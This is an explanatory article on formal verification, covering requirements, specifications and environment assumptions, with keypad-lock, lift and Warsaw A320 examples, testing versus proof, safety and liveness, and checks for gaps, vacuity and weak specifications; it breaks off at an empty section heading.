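# Formal verification: proving that specifications meet requirements and that systems meet their specifications

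## What has to be proved, and what a proof adds to testing

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show how a system behaves on every input, including the great majority that nobody will ever try. Engineers apply it to programs, computer chips and the designs of larger systems, and they usually have a computer check the proof. They have to show that a system will give people what they need if it meets its specification, which is a precise description of its behaviour, and that the system as built does meet it.

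A building has a door with a keypad lock, and the people who run the building want only authorised people to get through. This is the *requirement*, a condition in the world that people want the system to bring about or maintain. The lock can't detect who is at the door or whether they are authorised. It can only register key presses and move a bolt. So the engineer writes a *specification*, a precise statement of how the system must behave at its boundary with the environment. The lock must draw back the bolt for five seconds when someone enters the valid code, and at no other time. After five wrong codes in a row, it must accept no code until a manager resets it.

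*Environment assumptions* connect key presses to authorised people. They are statements about the world around the lock that the engineer assumes are true whatever the lock does, for instance that authorised people can remember the code and don't tell it to anyone else. The *implementation* is what somebody builds, in this case the keypad, the motor and the program that runs them.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set much of this vocabulary in their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. According to *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course glossary, they sorted statements by grammatical mood. Assumptions are indicative and describe the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. Requirements and specifications express wishes, and a specification is a wish that a programmer can implement directly. Zave later summed up the paper by saying that for requirements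 the environment is "the only thing". Many textbooks and standards call the specification "the requirements", which makes it easy to overlook the gap between the two.

### Two tasks that fail separately

A *satisfaction argument* has to show that the specification and the environment assumptions together entail the requirement. A separate proof has to show that the implementation meets the specification. Either can succeed while the other fails.

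Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, imagines the lock in a care home whose residents cannot remember their passwords and so share them. Every keypad works as it should, but anyone can walk through any door. Debugging the program would not help, because it has no bug. The satisfaction argument has a gap if the engineer never wrote down the assumption that people keep their passwords to themselves. If the engineer did write it down, the argument is valid but has a false premise.

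A failure of this kind contributed to two deaths at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. In Easterbrook's simplified version, the flight software had to allow reverse thrust (engine power that slows an aircraft after landing) exactly when sensors registered that the wheels were turning. The engineers assumed that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. A Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway, the computer did not detect the landing, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust before the plane ran off the end of the runway. Other factors contributed, but Easterbrook considers this failure a major one.

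Suppose instead that people in the office do keep their codes to themselves, but the program counts wrong codes in a single byte, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255. The program keeps counting during a lockout, so the 256th wrong code takes the counter back to 0 and ends the lockout without a manager. An intruder therefore gets five guesses that can open the lock in every 256 entries, and can try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about half a million entries. The lock fails the requirement here only because it doesn't meet its specification.

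According to Easterbrook, whether a program meets a precise specification is an entirely objective question, so a machine could answer it. The satisfaction argument could be just as objective, but writing requirements and assumptions that precisely is hard and expensive, so people usually check the argument by hand, if at all. No proof establishes that the assumptions are true or that the requirement is what people really want. Those are judgements about the world, and reasonable people can differ on them.

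### How far testing goes

Pressing the keys and watching the bolt is sometimes enough to show that the lock meets its specification. A lock with a four-digit code and no memory has 10,000 possible inputs, and a test rig could try them all in an afternoon. As the programmer Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, trying every input proves a program correct, and so does trying every input in whatever range people care about.

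But this lock counts wrong codes, so what it does next depends on what people typed earlier. There are 10,000¹⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of just ten codes, and the fault in the counter appears only after more than 250 codes.

Testing every input can be just as impractical for a calculation without any memory. Suppose that the valid code changes with time, and that the program finds the current code by dividing the clock reading by the length of time each code is valid. If both numbers are 64-bit integers, there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 10²² years, roughly 700 billion times the age of the universe.

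The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this argument in *Notes on Structured Programming*, when computers were far slower. A machine at his university had a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers, and he calculated that trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs would take more than 10,000 years. On current hardware, at a billion multiplications a second, the job takes about seven months, and a thousand processors could finish it in five hours. The argument still holds because each bit added to both inputs quadruples the work, so testing 64-bit inputs, which are 37 bits longer, takes 4³⁷ times as many multiplications.

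All of those multiplications matter, even though the circuit will only ever perform a tiny fraction of them, because, as Dijkstra argues, nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" also relies on all of them being right, since the phrase is meant to avoid thinking about particular values. The chance of an error also grows with the size of the program. If a program has 1,000 parts and each is right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance that the whole program is right is only about 37%.

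Dijkstra concluded that testing a mechanism as a black box can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. Showing that none remain requires examining the mechanism's internal structure.

### What a machine-checked proof is

The simplest program for the lock's division uses repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, it sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. Then, while y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q.

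The equation x = r + y·q holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each round of the loop replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1. Since (r − y) + y·(q + 1) = r + y·q, the equation holds after a round if it held before, and therefore holds after any number of rounds. A statement like this, true at the start and still true after every step, is called an *invariant*. The loop ends only when r < y, and at that point q and r are the correct quotient and remainder, so a few lines of algebra cover all 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs.

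Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), wrote out this proof in twelve numbered lines. Beside each line he named its justification: an axiom, a small lemma about arithmetic, or a rule applied to earlier lines. Checking such a proof takes no insight, so a computer can do it. Hoare's axiom for assignments, for example, is a pattern of symbols, and the checker only has to see whether the line fits it. In a machine-checked proof, every step is an instance of an explicit rule, and a program has checked each one. The check doesn't depend on how anyone came up with the proof. Hoare found formal proofs "excessively tedious", which is a good reason to have a machine check them.

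Hoare adapted his method from one that Floyd (1967) described for flowcharts in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*. Floyd attached a statement to each arrow and checked the boxes one at a time, and Hoare applied the idea to program text. Floyd credited earlier ideas of Perlis and Gorn. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the approach back to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing checked a routine for computing factorials in much the same way.

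The proof depends on the rules being correct. A verification tool is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. Floyd expressed this through counterexamples, meaning concrete values for which the statement before a command is true but the statement after it is false once the command has run. Rules are acceptable, or "consistent" in Floyd's term, only if nothing that passes them has a counterexample. Soundness relates the tool to a mathematical description of the programming language. It doesn't cover whether the compiler and the chip match that description. They belong to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold of the real lock but that nobody has proved correct.

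### Safety and liveness

Hoare's theorem does not exclude y = 0. In that case y ≤ r is always true, each round leaves r unchanged, and the program runs forever. The theorem is still true because it covers only runs that end. In the lock, a code period of zero would freeze the keypad, so the door would never open for anyone, including an intruder.

A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the bolt never draws back without a valid code. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the bolt drawing back after someone enters a valid code when there is no lockout. A bolt welded in place satisfies the safety property, so the lock needs the liveness property too.

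The terms come from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Floyd had proved separately that a program gives the right answer if it stops and that it does stop. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that few of the algorithms he was studying were supposed to stop, so he needed something more general. A lock's program also isn't supposed to stop until the battery dies.

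Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definition of liveness that people now use and set it beside one for safety. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of runs:

- P is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can put things right.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, however bad it looks, has some continuation that satisfies P.

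They also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two kinds cover everything one can express this way.

A test can show that the lock violates the safety property, because a recording of the bolt drawing back without a valid code is proof. No recording of a closed bolt can show that the lock violates the liveness property, because the bolt might open just after the recording stops. Wayne observes in *safety and liveness* that real specifications carry an implicit time limit. Making that limit explicit turns the liveness property into a safety property. "The bolt draws back within two seconds of a valid code" is a safety property, because if the bolt is still closed after two seconds, opening later can't undo the violation.

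Safety and liveness also call for different kinds of proof. The main tool for safety is an invariant. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that decreases with every step and cannot decrease forever. If y is at least 1, the remainder r is such a quantity, because it decreases by at least 1 each round and never goes below zero. Floyd's own division example required y to be positive and included a similar argument.

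### Why no tool settles every case

No program can correctly decide, for every lock program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop. Suppose such a decider existed. Then we could write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses the decider to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and loops forever if the answer is yes or stops if it is no. When the second program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the decider predicts, so the decider is wrong.

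Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1951 to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One such property is the lock's requirement, "never draws back the bolt without a valid code". For any program A, we can write a lock program that keeps the bolt closed while it runs A and draws it back if A ever finishes. This lock is safe exactly if A runs forever, so a perfect checker for the requirement could decide whether A stops, which Turing showed no program can do for every A.

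The theorems apply to programs with unlimited memory. A real lock has a finite number of states, but that can still be too many to check one by one, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. The theorems rule out a single automatic method that always finishes and is always right about every program, so every real tool either needs human help, sometimes fails to finish, sometimes gives a wrong answer, or handles only some programs. Neither theorem prevents anyone from proving a particular program correct, as the division example shows.

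Some tools are automatic and sound but reject some correct programs. They analyse an approximation that includes everything the program can do, so their approval is strong evidence that the program is correct, but the approximation may also include behaviour that never occurs. Suppose the lock program contains a command to draw back the bolt that runs only if n·(n + 1) is odd. The command never runs, since one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, but a tool that ignores this arithmetic will raise a false alarm about a possible break-in. The type checkers built into many programming languages make the same trade-off.

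Other tools need help from a person. Floyd already suggested that a programmer could supply the statements at the entrances and at one point in each innermost loop, and that a machine could try to fill in the rest. The equation x = r + y·q is the kind of statement a person would supply. Wayne describes using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, on a function that finds the element before a given one in a list. Dafny caught a real fault, an attempt to read before the start of the list. After Wayne fixed it, Dafny reported that the list might be empty, which could not happen at that point, and it needed a hint to prove that. Wayne later noticed that the revised specification was itself wrong for some lists, so rejecting the program would have been correct anyway.

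Wayne concludes that testing is more robust, because a little testing may well find a real bug while a little proving often yields nothing. This seems right about proofs that depend on a person's hints. It is much less convincing for tools that check every run up to some bound and produce a concrete counterexample. By treating all wrong codes alike, such a tool can quickly check every sequence of 200 entries. But it would still pass the faulty lock at that bound, because the shortest violation takes 257 entries. After 256 wrong codes, a valid code opens the door, even though only a manager should be able to end the lockout.

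## Deriving a specification from requirements

Someone who calls a lift wants the car to come and stop level with the floor. The lift's controller can only switch a motor and read sensors, so an engineer has to work out how it should switch the motor to bring the car level. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses this example to explain the account of requirements that Jackson and Zave had developed.

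Jackson calls the thing to be built the machine. The environment is the part of the world it has to affect, here the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers. The machine and the environment interact only through *shared phenomena*, which are events and states that belong to both. "The motor switches on" is a shared event caused by the controller. "The sensor at floor 2 is on" is a shared state caused by the environment. A passenger giving up waiting and walking away is an event in the environment alone.

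A requirement can mention anything in the environment, and customers mostly care about things some way from the machine. A specification can mention only shared phenomena, and can demand only actions that the machine controls. Jackson wrote the satisfaction argument as

E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the environment assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means "entails": anyone who accepts E and S can derive R by logic alone. Zave adds that the framework makes it possible to say exactly when requirements work is finished.

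### The lift in numbers

Jackson lists these properties of the lift, among others:

- If the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- A floor's sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- If the motor switches off while the car is rising, the car rises a further 8 inches and halts.

The controller should therefore start the motor, wait for the sensor at the right floor and switch the motor off. A rising car turns the sensor on 8.25 inches below the floor. If the motor stops at that instant, the car halts 0.25 inches below the floor.

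No real controller reacts instantly. Suppose that the car rises at 20 inches a second and that the requirement allows an error of 0.25 inches either way. During a delay of d seconds the car rises another 20d inches, so relative to the floor it halts at

−8.25 + 20d + 8 = 20d − 0.25 inches.

This has to lie between −0.25 and 0.25, so d can be at most 0.025 seconds. The specification for stopping is then:

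- When the car is rising to a floor and that floor's sensor turns on, switch the motor off within 0.025 seconds.
- Until that sensor turns on, do not switch the motor off.

According to Jackson, every specification must reduce to statements of two forms: "whenever c, cause e within time t" and "whenever c, do not permit e". The condition c may depend only on past shared phenomena, and the machine must control e. A programmer who knows nothing about lifts can implement such statements and prove that the program meets them. For example, a program that reads the sensor every 20 milliseconds and takes up to 4 more to act is fast enough, but one that reads it every 30 milliseconds isn't.

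The speed of the car is an assumption too. If someone fits a motor that raises the car at 24 inches a second, a program with a delay of 24 milliseconds still meets its specification. But the car can now stop about 0.33 inches high, even if it still coasts only 8 inches.

### Why the assumptions have to be on paper

Suppose the engineer forgets to write down the 8 inches of coasting. In this building, the car may still stop level whenever the remaining assumptions and the specification hold, but that implication is true only because of a fact about the lift that is missing from E. Jackson asks for entailment, which means that R must follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Nobody can derive R without the coasting distance, so attempting the derivation exposes the gap. If the engineer settled for the implication, replacing the brake might make it false, and no document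 would connect the brake to the requirement.

Writing down E also shows whether any machine could meet the requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. The requirement is easy to state precisely, but an ordinary lift cannot identify passengers. No program can fix that, so someone has to change the equipment or drop the requirement.

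The assumptions must describe the world as it will be once the machine is running. This is hard when people are involved, because they adapt. If the keypad lock from the previous section keeps locking people out, they may start to wedge the door open.

Every term in E also needs a rule, which Jackson calls a designation, for recognising the thing it refers to. In 1979, a control panel at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant showed a valve as shut when it was open, which contributed to the accident. The indicator actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson argues that the lack of an explicit designation for "valve shut" made this mistake easy.

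If the derivation fails, engineers can strengthen the specification, assume more about the environment or weaken the requirement. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) illustrates this with a railway crossing whose gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. Its first specification lowers the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. The requirement follows only if the gate comes down within 10 seconds and trains travel slower than 20 metres a second (72 km/h). Adding those assumptions is quick and therefore tempting, but someone has to check that they are true. A train at 100 km/h, for example, covers the 200 metres in 7.2 seconds and could reach the crossing before the gate is down. Even a valid derivation doesn't protect a driver who is already on the tracks when the gate comes down, because the requirement doesn't cover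 that case.

### The landing at Warsaw

The braking logic in the Warsaw accident was more complicated than in Easterbrook's simplified version, which involved only turning wheels. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the aircraft had different conditions for each means of slowing down:

- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. They also extended if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
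- The thrust reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.
- The wheel brakes worked once the wheels on both legs passed a speed that the brake computer calculated. (Elsewhere the same report gives 72 knots for the brakes as well, which contradicts this.)

Fully deployed spoilers and reversers are dangerous in flight, so they should work only when the aircraft is on the runway. The logic used the shock absorbers and wheel speeds as evidence that the aircraft was on the runway.

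The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind, but by then they had a strong tailwind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The nose wheel followed three seconds later. The left leg registered contact nine seconds after the right one, 1,525 metres along the runway.

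At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the weight. The aircraft weighed nearly 59 tonnes, and a little over a fifth of that weight, shared equally between the two legs, would have compressed both shock absorbers. The wheel-speed condition did not release the spoilers either, although the aircraft was moving at more than twice 72 knots. Heavy rain had left a layer of water on the runway, and a lightly loaded tyre can slide on water without spinning up.

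During those nine seconds the pilots tried the brakes and selected full reverse thrust, and neither worked. They had no way to override the lock-out. Once the left leg registered contact, the spoilers took two seconds to extend fully and the reversers took five to reach full power. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers operated according to their stated conditions. The false premise was that an aircraft on the runway will promptly meet those conditions.

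The commission, however, named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. It listed the aircraft's design as something that also affected the crew's actions. Based on the second-by-second table in the University of Bielefeld's copy of the report, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 1.95 metres per second every second after the left leg registered contact. At that rate from the first touch, it would have stopped about 2,730 metres along the runway, 70 metres from the end. This rough estimate can't settle whether the aircraft would have stopped in time, especially since brakes grip poorly while the wings still carry the weight. It does suggest that the fast, late touchdown had used up nearly all of the margin before the braking logic made any difference.

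### Looking for missing requirements

There is also older evidence, beyond the single accident at Warsaw, that requirements are a common source of dangerous errors. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the NASA spacecraft Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. In about half of these (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly.

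Lutz then traced the errors to their causes. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. The main cause of the other errors was that people had not recognised or understood the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause involved a missing requirement. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase.

Voyager was launched in 1977 and Galileo in 1989, and the counts leave out whatever testing missed, so the percentages are no guide to software written today. But later NASA work had similar findings. A team writing for NASA (2013) traced most of 130 root causes to poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, rather than to coding errors. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, studied how problems after launch changed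 the software requirements of seven spacecraft. Most of the changes added requirements for rare events or hardware failures, and few corrected wrong requirements.

A satisfaction argument can't reveal a missing requirement, because it starts from the requirements people have written down. Hazard analysis instead works backwards from the harm. One example of a hazard is a lift car moving while its doors are open.

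A *fault tree* puts the hazard at the top and breaks it into causes joined by AND or OR. The hazard occurs if the doors are open AND the car moves. The car moves if the controller switches the motor on, OR the motor's relay sticks closed, OR the brake slips. Since the doors open at every stop, one stuck relay is enough to cause the hazard. An engineer might add a second relay in series, so that both have to stick. If each sticks once in 10,000 stops, independently of the other, both stick together once in 100 million. Two relays from the same faulty batch are not independent, so both could stick together far more often. A safety guide for launch vehicles from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, includes a fault tree for an engine that fails to shut down.

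Fault trees work best for parts that break. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find accidents that can also happen when every part works as designed. For the lift, it goes like this:

1. Name the loss and the hazard. A passenger could be injured because the car moves with its doors open. This gives a requirement: the car must not move unless the doors are closed.
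2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The controller commands the motor and the doors, and receives signals from a door switch and the floor sensors. A technician can override the controller.
3. For each command, ask whether it could cause the hazard if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or too late. "Motor on" is dangerous while the doors are open, including just before they finish closing. It is also dangerous if it continues after they start to open.
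4. Ask how each dangerous case could come about. Godfrey and colleagues give 2.25 seconds as the time lift doors take to close. A controller that simply waits 2.25 seconds before starting the motor will start it while a suitcase is holding the doors open. Or a technician may have bypassed the door switch for a test and forgotten to reconnect it.

The analysis adds a line to the specification that the motor must stay off unless the door switch reads "closed". It also adds the assumption that the switch reads "closed" only when the doors are closed. This assumption could fail, as in the case of the forgetful technician.

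In the Warsaw case, step 3 would have included asking what happens if the reversers fail to deploy after touchdown. That question looks obvious now. Even so, it might not have led anyone to consider a landing with one lightly loaded leg, and no method guarantees a complete list of requirements.

Checklists take less work. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, ask whether the specification covers out-of-range values for every input, and what the software should do if an expected input never arrives. The lift specification derived above does not handle a missing input. It keeps the motor on until the sensor turns on, so if the sensor is dead, the car goes past its floor and keeps rising. A timeout would fix this. If floors are 120 inches apart, the car should reach a new sensor about every 6 seconds, so the controller could switch the motor off if 7 seconds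 pass without one. Tools can find some such gaps automatically.

### Measuring and monitoring the assumptions

Godfrey and colleagues point out that showing a model of the world is right takes observation. The 8 inches of coasting, for example, has to be measured. Suppose technicians measure a thousand stops, with the car empty and full, and find that it coasts between 7.9 and 8.1 inches. If the motor stops as soon as the sensor turns on, the car can now halt 0.35 inches low, which breaks the requirement. When the calculation is redone with the measured range, the controller has to wait between 0.005 and 0.02 seconds after the sensor turns on before it switches the motor off. Physical models of aircraft, trains and cars need the same kind of measured ranges.

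A thousand good stops don't prove that the next one will be good, and brakes wear. The lift can monitor part of the assumption. If the floor sensor turns off again as the car comes to rest, the car has stopped more than 0.25 inches high. But a car that stops an inch low leaves the sensor on, just as a level car does, so detecting low stops would require another sensor.

Other assumptions are true only most of the time. Godfrey and colleagues give the example that 99.99% of drivers stop at a red light. If 10,000 drivers a day meet a red light, about one of them will drive through it. They advise engineers to consider how likely each assumption is to fail and how serious the consequences would be, and then decide whether the system should guard against it. Where power cuts are common, for instance, a traffic light can have a battery that lets it flash red in all directions, so that every driver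 has to stop.

Assumptions can also go out of date. Araújo, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*, reviewed 75 papers and found that maintaining knowledge of the environment over the long term is a recurring problem, as are acquiring it and stating it formally. Sometimes an assumption can be checked against existing data. The flight recorder at Warsaw logged when each landing-gear leg registered contact. An airline with such records could learn how often the assumption fails on landings with plenty of runway left by counting those in which one leg registers contact several seconds after the other.

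## Checking a specification for gaps and errors

If a specification is wrong, a proof that the program meets it shows only that the program has the same mistake. A reviewer can find many of these mistakes before anyone writes the program. The checks that take the least effort come first, and a reviewer can do them without knowing what the system is for.

### Missing and overlapping cases

Suppose the building's manager wants the keypad lock to slow intruders down before it shuts them out. An engineer writes the new rule as a table:

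| Wrong codes in a row | What the lock does with the next code |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | checks it at once |
| 3 or 4 | waits ten seconds, then checks it |
| more than 5 | refuses it until a manager resets the lock |

After three wrong codes, two rows apply and they disagree. After five, no row applies and the programmer has to guess. If n is the number of wrong codes, the table should have two properties:

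- *Coverage*: every possible n satisfies at least one of the conditions n ≤ 3, 3 ≤ n ≤ 4 and n > 5. The value 5 satisfies none of them.
- *Disjointness*: no n satisfies two of the conditions. The value 3 satisfies the first two.

This is easy to see in a table about one small number. Real tables combine many variables, so it makes sense to have a computer search for the offending values. An SMT solver can do this. It is a program that decides whether some values make a formula over numbers, arrays and similar data true.

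*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) describes a trial of an automatic checker on the requirements document for the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft. The document used a table notation called SCR (Software Cost Reduction), and two teams had already reviewed it carefully. The checker reported 19 errors in 36 tables of conditions, and 17 of them were real. The other two were false alarms, because the tool had no information about how the settings of two input devices combine.

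All 17 real errors were missing cases. Nine of them left out the third possible value of a single variable. Three more arose because a revision increased the number of steering phases from three to four but left some tables unchanged. The reviewers had caught the overlaps but not the gaps. Heitmeyer and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because an overlap is visible in the table itself, while spotting a gap requires knowing every value a variable can take, and the document listed those values elsewhere or not at all.

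The checker also analyzed three much larger tables, totaling 700 rows, that define when the software changes modes. It found 57 overlaps. In one, the software could switch to either of two navigation modes when the Doppler radar became available between 70 and 80 degrees of latitude. A few of the overlaps are probably harmless because the events they describe can't happen. The analysis took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time. At the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, reviewers did the same kind of check by hand as part of a certification that cost over $40 million. The software engineer David Parnas observed that this work distracted them from harder questions about safety.

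Heimdahl and Leveson built a similar checker for the specification of TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of a possible collision. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that this checker, too, found errors an extensive manual review had missed.

These checks have two limits. First, an overlap they report may not be an error, because the engineer may have deliberately left a choice to the programmer. Second, in SCR, an event that a mode table doesn't mention leaves the mode unchanged, which keeps the tables short but also makes them complete by definition. If an engineer forgets to list the manager's reset, the table describes a lock that stays locked forever, and the checker reports no gap.

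### Properties that pass because nothing happens

An engineer might specify that a lock refuses every code whenever its counter of wrong codes stands at five. If the programmer mistakenly resets the counter to zero at four, it never reaches five, so a verification tool will report the rule as proved even though an intruder can keep guessing. The rule is *vacuous*, meaning that it holds only because the situation it describes never arises. If the engineer had written the rule in terms of the codes people type instead of the program's counter, the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake.

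Vacuous passes are common in practice. Beer and colleagues, who verified chip designs at IBM, reported in 1997 that typically about 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the description of the environment.

To check for vacuity, a reviewer can ask the tool for a run in which the counter reaches five. If there is no such run, something is wrong. A more general method is to alter part of the property and see whether it still passes. Ben-David and Kupferman write in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that most vacuity algorithms do this. If "refuses every code" can become "opens for every code" and the tool still reports a proof, the original wording constrained nothing.

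Ben-David and Kupferman also note that users see some vacuity warnings as meaningless, which doesn't fit well with Beer's "always". Some vacuous properties are clearly harmless. For example, a manufacturer might use one specification for all its locks, including a rule about what happens when the fire alarm goes off. That rule is vacuous in a building with no fire alarm, but it doesn't need fixing.

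Satisfaction arguments can be vacuous too. Suppose a technician replaces the lift's brake, and the engineer adds the assumption that a rising car coasts 6 inches after the motor switches off, but doesn't delete the old figure of 8 inches. The two assumptions contradict each other, so any claim about how a rising car stops now follows from them, including that it stops level with the floor. The engineer can catch this by using a solver to search for one concrete run in which a rising car stops and every assumption holds. Here the solver would find that no such run exists.

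### Specifications that are too weak

Suppose the lock records the times the door opened, and a program sorts them for the manager. The specification "the output is in order" is too weak, because a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The program doesn't meet it vacuously, since it runs and produces an output.

To rule this out, the specification must also require that each time appear equally often in the input and the output. If it required only that every time in one list appear somewhere in the other, the program could list 9:02 once even when the door had opened twice at 9:02.

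*Mutation* is a way to look for such weaknesses systematically. Someone plants faults in a working program, one at a time, and counts how many of the faulty versions (the *mutants*) the specification rules out. Here are five mutants of the sorting program:

| Mutant | "In order" | "In order, with the same times" | "In order, with each time equally often" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |
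| Drops repeated times | allowed | allowed | ruled out |
| Puts the latest time first | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Returns the list unsorted | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Swaps entries with equal times | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The three specifications rule out two, three and four of the five mutants, respectively. The last mutant survives because swapping two identical times changes nothing, so no specification could or should rule it out. But if each entry also records whose code opened the door, the swap changes who appears to have come in first at 9:02, and the manager has to decide whether that matters. Someone has to judge each surviving mutant in this way, so the count is only a rough guide.

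*User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (Bugrara, 2019) proposes using mutation to check the specifications of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. It also lists seven reasons why a prover may fail to prove something, including bugs in the prover and too little power to reason about the program. So a failed proof for a mutant doesn't show that the specification rules out the mutant, but a counterexample does. Researchers also use mutants to score specifications written by language models.

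A specification can also be weak because it covers too few inputs. For a function that takes a block of data, Bugrara couldn't easily work out the largest size the blockchain's machine could handle, and so restricted the specification to sizes up to 2¹⁶ bytes. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs. A mutant that goes wrong only above that size would survive and reveal the gap, but somebody would have to think of planting it.

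A high mutation score doesn't show that the original program is correct. A specification that transcribes what the program does will rule out every mutant that behaves differently, but it will also contain every mistake in the program.

### Running a specification against the real thing

When a specification describes something that already exists, people can compare the two. Arm's processor manuals, for example, define what each instruction does. Any proof about a program running on an Arm chip relies on those definitions, so they are part of the trusted base.

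*Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to turn the manuals for two families of ARM processor into a specification that a computer can execute. The manuals ran to more than 6,000 pages and included over 50,000 lines of pseudocode, program-like text that nobody had ever run. Fixing the pseudocode's grammar and type errors changed about 12% of the lines, though few of these errors would have confused a human reader.

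The gaps were more serious. In some places the manual had only an English comment where pseudocode should have been, and writing the missing code often revealed corner cases or required changes elsewhere. There was no pseudocode for the basic cycle in which the processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next, so Reid had to piece it together from remarks scattered across the manual. This code had to cover cases such as a memory fault interrupting the fetch.

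Once the specification could run, Arm tested it with the test suite it uses to approve its processors. For the v8-A family, this suite has 11,000 tests, according to slides from ARM Research (2016). The team also compared the specification with simulators and with the designs of five processors then in development. When two of these disagree, either may be wrong, and Reid reports finding bugs in the specification, the simulators, the test suites and the processors. A specification that the chips don't follow can't be used to prove anything about them, even though Arm's specification defines what an Arm processor is and so, in one sense, can't be wrong.

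Tests like these compare the processor's behavior with the specification, but they are poor at showing what must never happen. Reid points out in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* that someone could extend the specification in a way that breaks a basic security rule without anybody noticing. Reid therefore translated the general rules stated in English in the manual into 61 formal statements, of which 38 were invariants and 23 were other properties that should hold after every step.

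As in the proof for the division program, the invariants must hold at the start, here when the processor is switched on, and every step must preserve them. Reid translated the 15,000 lines of the v8-M specification into about 500,000 lines of formulas and used an SMT solver to search for a step that breaks one of the statements. If the solver shows that no such step exists, the statement is proved. If it finds one, that step is a counterexample, which an engineer can trace through like an ordinary bug.

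All the invariants held at switch-on. The results for a single step, as Reid reported them in 2017, depended on whether TrustZone was enabled. This is a feature that keeps secure programs apart from the others:

| | Proved | Broken by a counterexample | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone off | 57 | 1 | 3 |
| TrustZone on | 52 | 2 | 7 |

The missing answers matter more than their number suggests. With TrustZone off, two of the three concerned invariants, and every other proof assumes that all the invariants hold before the step. If the processor can reach a state that breaks one of them, the other proofs don't apply to what happens next. Reid therefore treated the work as a way to find bugs, not as a guarantee. It found twelve bugs, including two security bugs, in a specification that had already been tested extensively. *Who guards the guards?* (Reid, 2017) reports that Arm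 has fixed all twelve.

A counterexample also doesn't show whether the specification or the rule is wrong. Reid didn't yet know which was wrong for the one property that failed with TrustZone off. The rules came from the same manual as the pseudocode, so if both reflected the same misunderstanding, the solver would find no conflict.

### Errors in the specifications of verified code

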